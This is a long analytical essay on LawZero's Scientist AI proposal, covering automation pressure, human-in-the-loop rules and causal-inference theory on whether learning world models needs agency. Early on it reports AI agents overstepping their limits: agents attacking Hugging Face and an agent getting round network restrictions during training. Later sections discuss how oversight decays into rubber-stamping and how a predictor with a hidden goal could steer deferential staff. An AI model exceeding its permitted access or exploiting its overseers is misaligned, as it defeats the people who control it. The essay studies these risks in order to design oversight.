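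LawZero is in this race itself, since building a Scientist AI is AI research. If its staff approved every ten-minute test by hand while other companies' agents ran thousands overnight, LawZero could fall behind long before anyone connected its predictor to a laboratory. It could let software run the tests and still satisfy consequence invariance, provided the software compared versions only by scores calculated from the fixed dataset. The safety argument restricts what training rewards and doesn't require a person to start each test.

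### What slows automation down

The companies that have automated most have also had to pause some of their work. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, after an agent got round network restrictions during training, OpenAI announced that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

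A laboratory that depended on one of those models to run its robots would have had to stop or find another model, whereas people could have gone on running experiments proposed by a predictor without tools. But only long interruptions would make the human-run arrangement faster. In the cell-growth example, the closed loop could stand idle for three months of the year and still get as much done.

Some of the people competing to develop AI want to slow down. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. AFP (2026) reported that workers at major AI companies had resigned with warnings about the pace. We would expect this behavior from people in the position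 of the two drug companies in the cell-growth race, where each would prefer that both slow down but neither gains by slowing down alone. None of these statements would prevent a company from changing its mind.

Law is a firmer obstacle. Studies on patients need an ethics committee's permission, and licences for dangerous organisms and radioactive materials usually make a named person responsible. Competition can't remove those steps without a change in the law, though a company could automate everything that leads up to them. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will persist. One example in the essay is the American military drone programme, which had trouble hiring enough pilots. Gwern sees signs that operational pressure was reducing human control to a formality, despite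 official promises to keep a person in charge.

Liability affects the cost $c$ in the drug example, which counts only the losses the company itself bears. If courts make the company pay for a tenth of the harm it causes, the extra harm in the cell-growth race would have to reach 3.4 times the value of the market before it deterred automation. If the company has to pay for all of the harm, the threshold falls to 34% of the market's value. Insurers might have a similar effect by charging more for unattended laboratories.

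### LawZero's own plans for agents

LawZero intends to move beyond a system that only answers questions. Bengio's launch post, *Introducing LawZero*, already mentioned exploring how a trustworthy predictor could be used to design safe AI agents. LawZero now describes its research as a "multi-step pathway to safe advanced AI". Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a legitimate role for agency if it sits in explicit code that people can audit, instead of being hidden in the predictor.

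In a laboratory, a scaffold could send the generator's designs to robots whenever the guardrail estimates that the risk is low. People would write and audit the rules, but they wouldn't run the experiments. The human-run experiments in the 2025 paper may therefore be a temporary stage. Automating them wouldn't necessarily mean giving in to competition, since the proposal's main aim was always to avoid hidden goals.

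It does take the design beyond its safety argument, which covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact. Two details of their guardrail would need care in a laboratory.

The first is what happens when the guardrail refuses. The argument assumes that withholding an answer is cautious because nothing happens as a result, but an agent needs a safe action to fall back on. Suppose a robot is halfway through adding a reagent that heats a flask, and the next command would open the cooling valve. If the guardrail blocks that command because the reaction looks dangerous, it increases the danger. Somebody would have to work out a safe way to stop at every stage of every procedure.

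The second is the number of decisions. Bengio and colleagues mention that designers could divide a fixed risk budget among the system's releases. Small risks roughly add up, so if a laboratory accepts a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, a human-run loop with ten experiments in each of 36 rounds could allow each experiment a risk of about one in 36,000. A closed loop with 5,000 experiments in each of 49 rounds could allow each only about one in 25 million. Estimates that small are very hard to check against experience, so automation requires a more accurate predictor while removing the people who might notice its mistakes.

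### Rules that would keep a person in the loop

A rule that binds every competitor removes the reason to automate first. The rule needs to specify which human job it protects, because each job leaves different evidence.

| Rule | What an inspector could check | How a laboratory could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A person physically starts each run | locks, cameras and network connections on the equipment | one person starts a batch of thousands |
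| A named person approves each design | time stamps on the approvals | the person signs without reading |
| No result leads to another experiment until a person decides | the gap between a result and the next run | software writes the decision and the person clicks |
| Suppliers sell dangerous materials only to a named, licensed person | sales records | the laboratory buys in another country |

Inspectors can use the records to check whether people are really making the decisions. If one scientist approved 5,000 designs in an eight-hour day, she spent under six seconds on each, and an inspector could tell without any technical knowledge that she hadn't read them. If a robot regularly starts a new batch at three in the morning, four minutes after the last result, nobody is deciding anything in between. Inspectors could also plant flawed protocols, as a laboratory might when testing its own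 staff, and publish how many the staff caught.

LawZero could do some enforcement itself if it runs the predictor on its own computers. It could limit how many experiment proposals each customer receives in a day, refuse to send them directly to laboratory machines, and check its logs for customers who return with new results faster than people could have produced them. These measures would not affect a customer who switched to a competitor's agent.

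AI research is harder to police because an automated experiment on a computer looks much like any other program, and an inspector outside the company can't see what is running. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could read the logs and see who or what had started each run. But they would be there at the company's invitation, so a government that wanted to rely on their findings would probably need to give them a legal right to stay.

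Agreements between countries raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. TVN24 reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called in September 2026 for a world body to oversee AI, independent of the companies that develop it. The SALT agreements dealt with missile launchers, which satellites could count. Satellites can't show whether a laboratory has a technician in it, so a treaty on closed loops would depend on visits, shared records and controls on the sale of materials.

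Such a treaty might best begin with experiments on dangerous organisms. An accident could do enormous harm, the laboratories already work under licences, and many of the experiments are slow enough that a human step adds only a few per cent to the time they take.

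## Does human experimentation concede that learning a world model needs agency?

Whether technicians or robots run the experiments, something has to act on the world before a Scientist AI can see any results. A critic could reasonably object that a plan to do science without agency depends on agents for its evidence. That objection combines three claims:

1. The data must contain interventions.
2. Somebody must choose the interventions in the light of what is already known.
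3. The learner itself must act or have goals.

The claim about data is mostly right. Choosing experiments well saves a lot of work but isn't strictly necessary, and the best-known theorems linking agents to world models don't show that a learner has to act.

### What watching can and can't settle

Scientists often draw a causal theory as a *causal graph*, in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. Some graphs, like the three theories of the wet lawn, can't be told apart by observation alone.

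Suppose a hospital has these records of 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild cases | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

Treated patients did better within each severity group, by 20 percentage points, but worse overall, by 4 points. Which comparison is fair depends on what caused what. If patients were already severe or mild when they arrived, and doctors mostly treated the severe cases, then the comparison within groups is fair, and 70% would recover if everyone were treated, against 50% if nobody were. If doctors instead gave the treatment without regard to the patient's condition, and the treatment itself made many cases severe, then the overall comparison is fair, and 58% would recover if everyone were treated,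 against 62% if nobody were.

The two graphs differ only in the direction of the arrow between severity and treatment, and both reproduce the table exactly. A million more records of the same kind would not show which graph is right, but a trial that assigned the treatment by coin toss would.

Observation without experiments can still reveal a lot about causal structure. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count 25 possible causal graphs without loops for three variables. If no hidden variable influences more than one of the three, unlimited observation can show which of 11 groups contains the true graph.

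| Arrows in the graph | Graphs | Groups that watching can separate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Two, both pointing at the same variable | 3 | 3 |
| Two, in any other arrangement | 9 | 3 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |

Two arrows that point at the same variable produce a pattern in the data that no other arrangement of two arrows produces. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn and are unrelated to each other. Knowing whether it rained then doesn't help you guess whether the sprinkler ran. But if the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. If all 25 graphs were equally likely beforehand, finding the right one would take 4.64 bits of information, and observation would supply about 3.21 of them on average. The hospital's graphs are in the last row, whose six graphs can't be told apart by observation.

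Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the general version of this result. They sort causal questions into three levels, seeing, doing and imagining, and name the hierarchy after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Seeing covers questions like "How many treated patients recover?", doing covers "How many would recover if we treated everyone?", and imagining covers "Would this patient, who had the treatment and died, have lived without it?" Answers at a higher level settle the questions below it. For example, a full account of every intervention includes ordinary observation, which *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats as an intervention that sets no variables.

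According to the *causal hierarchy theorem*, observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. The exceptions require probabilities that happen to balance exactly. This supports the critic who argued that nobody can find the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions.

The theorem limits what data can establish without assumptions, so suitable assumptions can sometimes replace an experiment. In the hospital example, a time stamp showing that doctors recorded severity before treatment would rule out treatment as its cause. The hospital could then use severity to explain the paradox without running a trial, although it would still have to assume that nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery. A Scientist AI gets such assumptions from its prior and from the dates attached to its data.

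### How many experiments 20 variables need

Eberhardt and colleagues also worked out how many experiments it takes to find a complete causal graph. In each experiment, somebody sets one or more variables at random and observes the rest. Setting one variable in a pair and leaving the other free shows whether the first influences the second. Leaving both free shows whether they are directly linked, and setting both shows nothing about that pair.

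Twenty variables form 190 pairs. The number of experiments needed depends on how many variables a laboratory can set at once:

| Most variables set in one experiment | Pairs that one experiment can test for direction | Experiments needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 36 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 |

For $N$ variables, the general result is $N-1$ experiments when a laboratory sets one variable at a time, and $\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$ when it can set any number at once.

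The five-experiment plan can be described by labeling the variables 0 to 19 and writing each label as five binary digits. The first experiment sets every variable whose first digit is 1, the second sets every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Variables 5 (00101) and 13 (01101) differ only in their second digit, so the second experiment sets variable 13 and leaves variable 5 free, which shows whether 13 influences 5. The first experiment leaves both free and shows whether they are linked. If they are linked and 13 doesn't influence 5, then 5 must influence 13. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so the plan covers every pair.

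These experiments can all be planned in advance, so a laboratory could run all five in a single ten-day round. Even when it can set only one variable at a time, choosing the next variable based on earlier results doesn't reduce the worst case below 19 experiments. That worst case arises when every variable is linked to every other. Real systems usually have fewer links, so good choices can often reduce the number of experiments needed.

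These numbers rest on generous assumptions. They assume that no unmeasured variable influences two of the 20, that there are no feedback loops, and that nobody selected the records in a biased way. The two electronic coins broke the first condition, since a hidden third coin might have driven both. Each experiment must also show exactly which variables are independent, which could take thousands of trials. Biologists can't always set variables at random either. Eberhardt and colleagues give the example of suppressing a gene, which lowers its activity but doesn't randomise it.

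### Interventions the learner didn't make

Data can contain *natural experiments*, events outside any research plan that set a variable independently of its usual causes. Suppose the hospital's supplier runs out of the drug for a month, so that no patient gets it, whatever their condition. Across all the records, 60% of patients recovered. During the shortage, the figure should fall to 50% if severity determined who got the treatment, and rise to 62% if the treatment caused the severity. With 1,000 patients that month, chance would be very unlikely to obscure the 12-point difference between these predictions. The comparison works only if the shortage has nothing to do with the patients' condition. It would be misleading if an epidemic of severe cases had used up the drug.

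Astronomers predict eclipses long in advance without experimenting on planets, but the laws they use also rest on experiments on Earth. Newton, for example, swung pendulums to test whether gravity accelerates all bodies equally, and confirmed it to about one part in a thousand. Astronomy therefore shows that a science can go a long way without intervening in its own subject, but it is weaker evidence that a learner could manage without data from any interventions.

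Even if a Scientist AI never proposed an experiment, it could also learn from the many interventions people have already recorded in the scientific literature, such as drug trials, gene deletions and chemical reactions. Bengio and colleagues expect such data to help because, they argue, interventions encourage a learner to separate one causal mechanism from another.

People had to act to produce that literature, but the Scientist AI can learn from it without acting, just as a historian can learn about a war without fighting in it. The more serious limitation is that recorded experiments cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. When two theories differ only in their predictions about an experiment that nobody has run, more reading won't distinguish between them. The Scientist AI should then report that it doesn't know which is right, however intelligent it is.

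### Do learners gain by choosing?

Psychologists have tested whether people learn causes better by intervening. Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, gave participants data from a causal chain and asked them to pick the model most likely to have produced it. Participants who intervened picked the right model more often than those who only watched, and two further experiments ruled out better information as the explanation.

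Sobel and Kushnir (2006), in *The importance of decision making in causal learning from interventions*, separated choosing an intervention from carrying it out. In their first experiment, people learned causal models better from interventions they had generated than from those another learner had generated. In the second, they learned better from interventions they had chosen than from ones they carried out on instruction. Performing the action wasn't enough to produce the benefit, so deciding what to do seems to have mattered.

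An ideal Bayesian learner would show no such difference. As with the two electronic coins, it would reach the same posterior from the same record whoever ran the experiments, as long as the choice of experiments depended only on that record.

People differ from ideal learners in ways that probably explain the results. Someone who chooses a test knows which question it should answer and watches for the relevant outcome. Someone who sees another person's tests has to work out the question, and may have been wondering about a different one. People also can't keep every possible theory in mind, so they can more easily use data that tests the theory they are considering.

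A neural network that approximates the posterior might share some of these weaknesses, since it can't consider every theory either. In a human-run loop, the experiment generator proposes experiments to reduce the system's own uncertainty, so the AI would be like the learner who chooses, and the technician like the one who follows instructions. If the psychology carries over, she would learn less from running an experiment than if she had chosen it herself, which is another reason to tell her which theories it is meant to distinguish.

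Unplanned interventions can also be enough to learn a world model when the world is small. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in a simulated environment with 20 states and five possible actions. Its training data came from a policy that picked actions at random, without a goal. With more of this data, the agent could achieve longer sequences of goals.

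Random choice becomes wasteful as the number of options grows. In the example with 20 variables, a laboratory that set one variable at a time needed 19 experiments. If it picked variables at random without tracking which ones it had tried, it would need about 52 on average to cover 19 different variables. A checklist, which has no goals, would eliminate this waste. But neither random choice nor a checklist would be practical for the enormous number of molecules a chemist might test, so the laboratory would need something that predicts which tests are worth running. The case for informed choice therefore rests on efficiency and is very strong in most of science, but it doesn't imply that the chooser needs any goal beyond reducing uncertainty.

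### From good decisions to a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), of Google DeepMind, provide the strongest formal link between agents and world models in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They ask what a system must know to keep making good decisions after conditions change. They measure the quality of a decision by its *regret*, how much worse its expected result is than the best achievable, and model changed conditions as interventions.

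Their method recovers what an agent knows by finding the point where its best decision changes. Suppose a market stallholder earns £30 by bringing umbrellas if her customers get wet and loses £10 if they stay dry. She should bring them whenever the chance of wet customers is above 25%. To find out how likely she thinks customers are to get wet if the market's awning is removed, we can offer her a mixture of two interventions. With probability $p$ somebody removes the awning, and otherwise somebody makes sure that everyone stays dry. If she starts bringing umbrellas when $p$ reaches 50%, she must think the chance of getting wet without the awning is 50%, because half of 50% is her 25% threshold.

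With enough questions of this kind, one can use the agent's decisions to reconstruct the whole causal graph, with its probabilities, over the variables that affect the result. An exact reconstruction requires the agent to decide optimally under all such mixtures. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and may miss some weak causal links.

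Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a similar result about agents that pursue goals over many steps. The agent lives in a fully visible world with fixed rules, and receives goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in sequence. Its failure rate $\delta$ is low if it succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent. Suppose that some action leads from one state to another with probability $P$. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then estimate $P$ with an error of at most

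$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and 0.033 for goals of 501 steps. Even an agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode the probability to within 0.1 if it can attempt goals of 501 steps.

The estimate again comes from either-or choices. For example, a robot might push a sticky door 100 times and choose beforehand whether to aim for more than $r$ openings or for $r$ or fewer. If its preference switches when $r$ is around 30, the door opens about 30% of the time.

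### The theorems don't run in reverse

These results show that capable agents contain world models, but not that a system must be an agent to acquire one. Similarly, every airline pilot can read a weather map, but people can learn to read one without flying a plane. The theorems also hold regardless of how the agent was trained, so they can't show that acting is the way to learn a world model.

Richens and Everitt use the word "agent" more broadly than Bengio and colleagues. Their main results cover tasks in which the decision doesn't influence the environment, such as classifying an image, so their theorem applies to systems that the Scientist AI proposal would call non-agentic. It implies that such a system needs a causal model to stay accurate under every intervention. They add that no system can learn that model if its training data don't identify it. This supports the claim that data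 must contain interventions or assumptions, but it doesn't settle who has to make them. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension of the theorem to decisions that do influence the environment.

Agency doesn't guarantee a world model either. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at single-step goals while its choices reveal nothing about how the world works. It needs knowledge of the world only when it must reach goals through several steps.

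The result in the other direction matters more for safety. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any goal defined over its variables, without new data. An approximate model gives approximately good decisions. Even if it learned without agency, a successful Scientist AI would therefore contain most of what a planner needs, and anyone who wanted an agent would only have to add a goal and a search for actions that serve it.

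### The argument for learning from experience

Some researchers expect the pursuit of reward to produce a world model as well as require one. Richens and Everitt cite a 2021 paper by Silver and colleagues when discussing the idea that general competence can emerge from narrow training objectives. Richens and Everitt's theorems offer an explanation, which is that an agent rewarded in many environments can't do well in all of them without a causal model, so training pushes it towards learning one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could come from acting and perceiving without any internal representation, because the world is its own best model.

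Richens and colleagues argue, against Brooks, that agents must learn a world model to handle long sequences of goals. But in fields that nobody can model in advance, they also expect some learning through interaction to be necessary, at whatever speed the environment allows. This is a good argument against a Scientist AI trained once on existing records and never updated, but a much weaker one against a human-run loop. In that loop, people keep running experiments and add the results to the next dataset, so the advantage an agent still has is speed.

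Richens and colleagues also take their result as a reason to build world models explicitly, and cite Yann LeCun's 2022 work as an example. Model-based agents of this kind plan using a separate model, so developers could in principle build and train the model without the planner, which is close to what Bengio and colleagues propose.

Another suggestion in the 2025 theorem paper would reverse that order. Since an agent's choices encode a world model, people could extract the model and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. This would be useful where a capable agent already exists, but using it to get a world model in the first place would require building the kind of system that Bengio and colleagues want to avoid.

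### Einstein's lift

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a different argument in *LLMs can't jump*, which 冷眸 (2026) translated into Chinese and discussed in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. *Induction* finds general rules in many examples, *deduction* works out what follows from accepted rules, and *abduction* invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that large language models are good at induction and deduction but lack the means for the abductive jump from experience to new axioms.

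Zahavy's case study is general relativity. When Einstein began work on this theory of gravity in 1907, Newton's theory fitted nearly every measurement. Experiments had confirmed to within one part in a billion that bodies fall equally fast. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Einstein instead imagined what a person inside a lift would feel, and realised that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. Zahavy concludes that scientific AI needs physically realistic world models in which it can test actions and work out what would have happened otherwise.

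Einstein's lift was a thought experiment, so this argument supports a need to imagine interventions, which a causal theory allows by design, but not a need to act on the real world. More laboratory work on falling bodies would probably have reconfirmed that all bodies fall equally fast. Physicists already knew this decisive fact but had not seen what it implied.

Zahavy's argument is a stronger challenge to how a Scientist AI finds its theories. The prior and the likelihood can rank general relativity above Newton's theory only after something has produced general relativity as a candidate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2025 paper, comparing the search for theories to a person with poor sight using an altimeter to find every mountain in the world. The altimeter gives the height of any place the person visits, but not the locations of unvisited mountains. They propose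 giving the system every theory that human scientists have already suggested, which would keep it from overlooking a known idea but wouldn't guarantee a new one.

An agent would face the same difficulty, since being able to run experiments doesn't supply hypotheses. A predictor might have helped Einstein at a later stage, though. By 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close to the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations couldn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. According to Zahavy, the mistake delayed the theory by two years. Checking whether one set of equations reduces to another requires inference, but not goals or experiments.

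### Where the agency goes

Bengio and colleagues maintain that the proposal concedes nothing. They write in their 2025 paper that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs, "obviating the need for reinforcement learning agents in scientific discovery". The evidence supports them if "agent" means a learner trained on rewards from the world, because nothing in the theorems or the experiment counts requires such a learner.

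This reply works best for a Scientist AI that learns only from existing records. Its learning would involve no new actions, so the safety argument could focus on the predictor. But the system would remain permanently uncertain about some questions. With only the original table and no time stamps, for example, it could never be sure whether the hospital's treatment helps or harms.

Once new experiments are part of the plan, it is more accurate to say that the proposal moves agency out of the learner. The three components of agency still exist in the laboratory, but in different places:

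| Component | Staff who question proposals | Staff who run whatever arrives | Robots under a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of acting | the staff | the staff, as the system directs | robots, as the code directs |
| Goals | people who set the research question | people at the outset, then the generator's score | rules that people wrote |
| Intelligence | Scientist AI and staff | mostly the Scientist AI | mostly the Scientist AI |

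When staff question proposals, the goals stay with people who can change their minds, explain themselves and answer for the results. This makes the arrangement safer, although it doesn't protect against people with bad goals. If robots replace the staff, safety depends on the scaffold's rules and the limits of the equipment. Bengio and colleagues allow for something similar. They think society might be able to operate narrow AI agents safely if each agent's actions are confined to one domain, such as running a robotic apparatus for drug discovery, with a Scientist AI as a guardrail.

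A harder objection is that the people and the predictor together make up one agent. Richens and Everitt describe agents as systems that choose actions to bring about an outcome, and that would act differently if they knew the consequences had changed. Their example is a firm that adjusts its prices to maximise profit. A laboratory with a Scientist AI fits this description. If its staff learned that a promising compound was poisonous, they would stop developing it, while the predictor would just return a higher probability of harm when asked.

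Laboratories were agents before they had AI, so a laboratory being an agent isn't alarming in itself. The important question is whose goals steer it. Suppose the generator narrows 1,024 possible experiments to a shortlist of eight, and a scientist picks one. Measured in bits, as information was earlier, the generator has done 7 bits of the selecting and the scientist 3. If she always runs the first experiment on the list, the generator has done all 10. The paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that people can drift into this kind of deference without deciding to.

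The drift would remove one of the design's two safeguards. Staff who carry out every proposal give the system back most of the means of acting that its designers removed, much as a person with locked-in syndrome can act through a carer's hands by blinking instructions. Safety then depends only on the system having no goals. A predictor that met consequence invariance and had no hidden goals would still be much safer than an ordinary agent in this position, because it would not be trying to use the staff. But if training had failed and the system did have a goal, the human step would no longer stop it.

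Treating the laboratory as a single agent also means testing the habits of its staff, not only the software. One check would be to give the staff the same proposals under two different research goals and see whether their choices change. If they run the same experiments either way, the proposals are setting the direction of the research.
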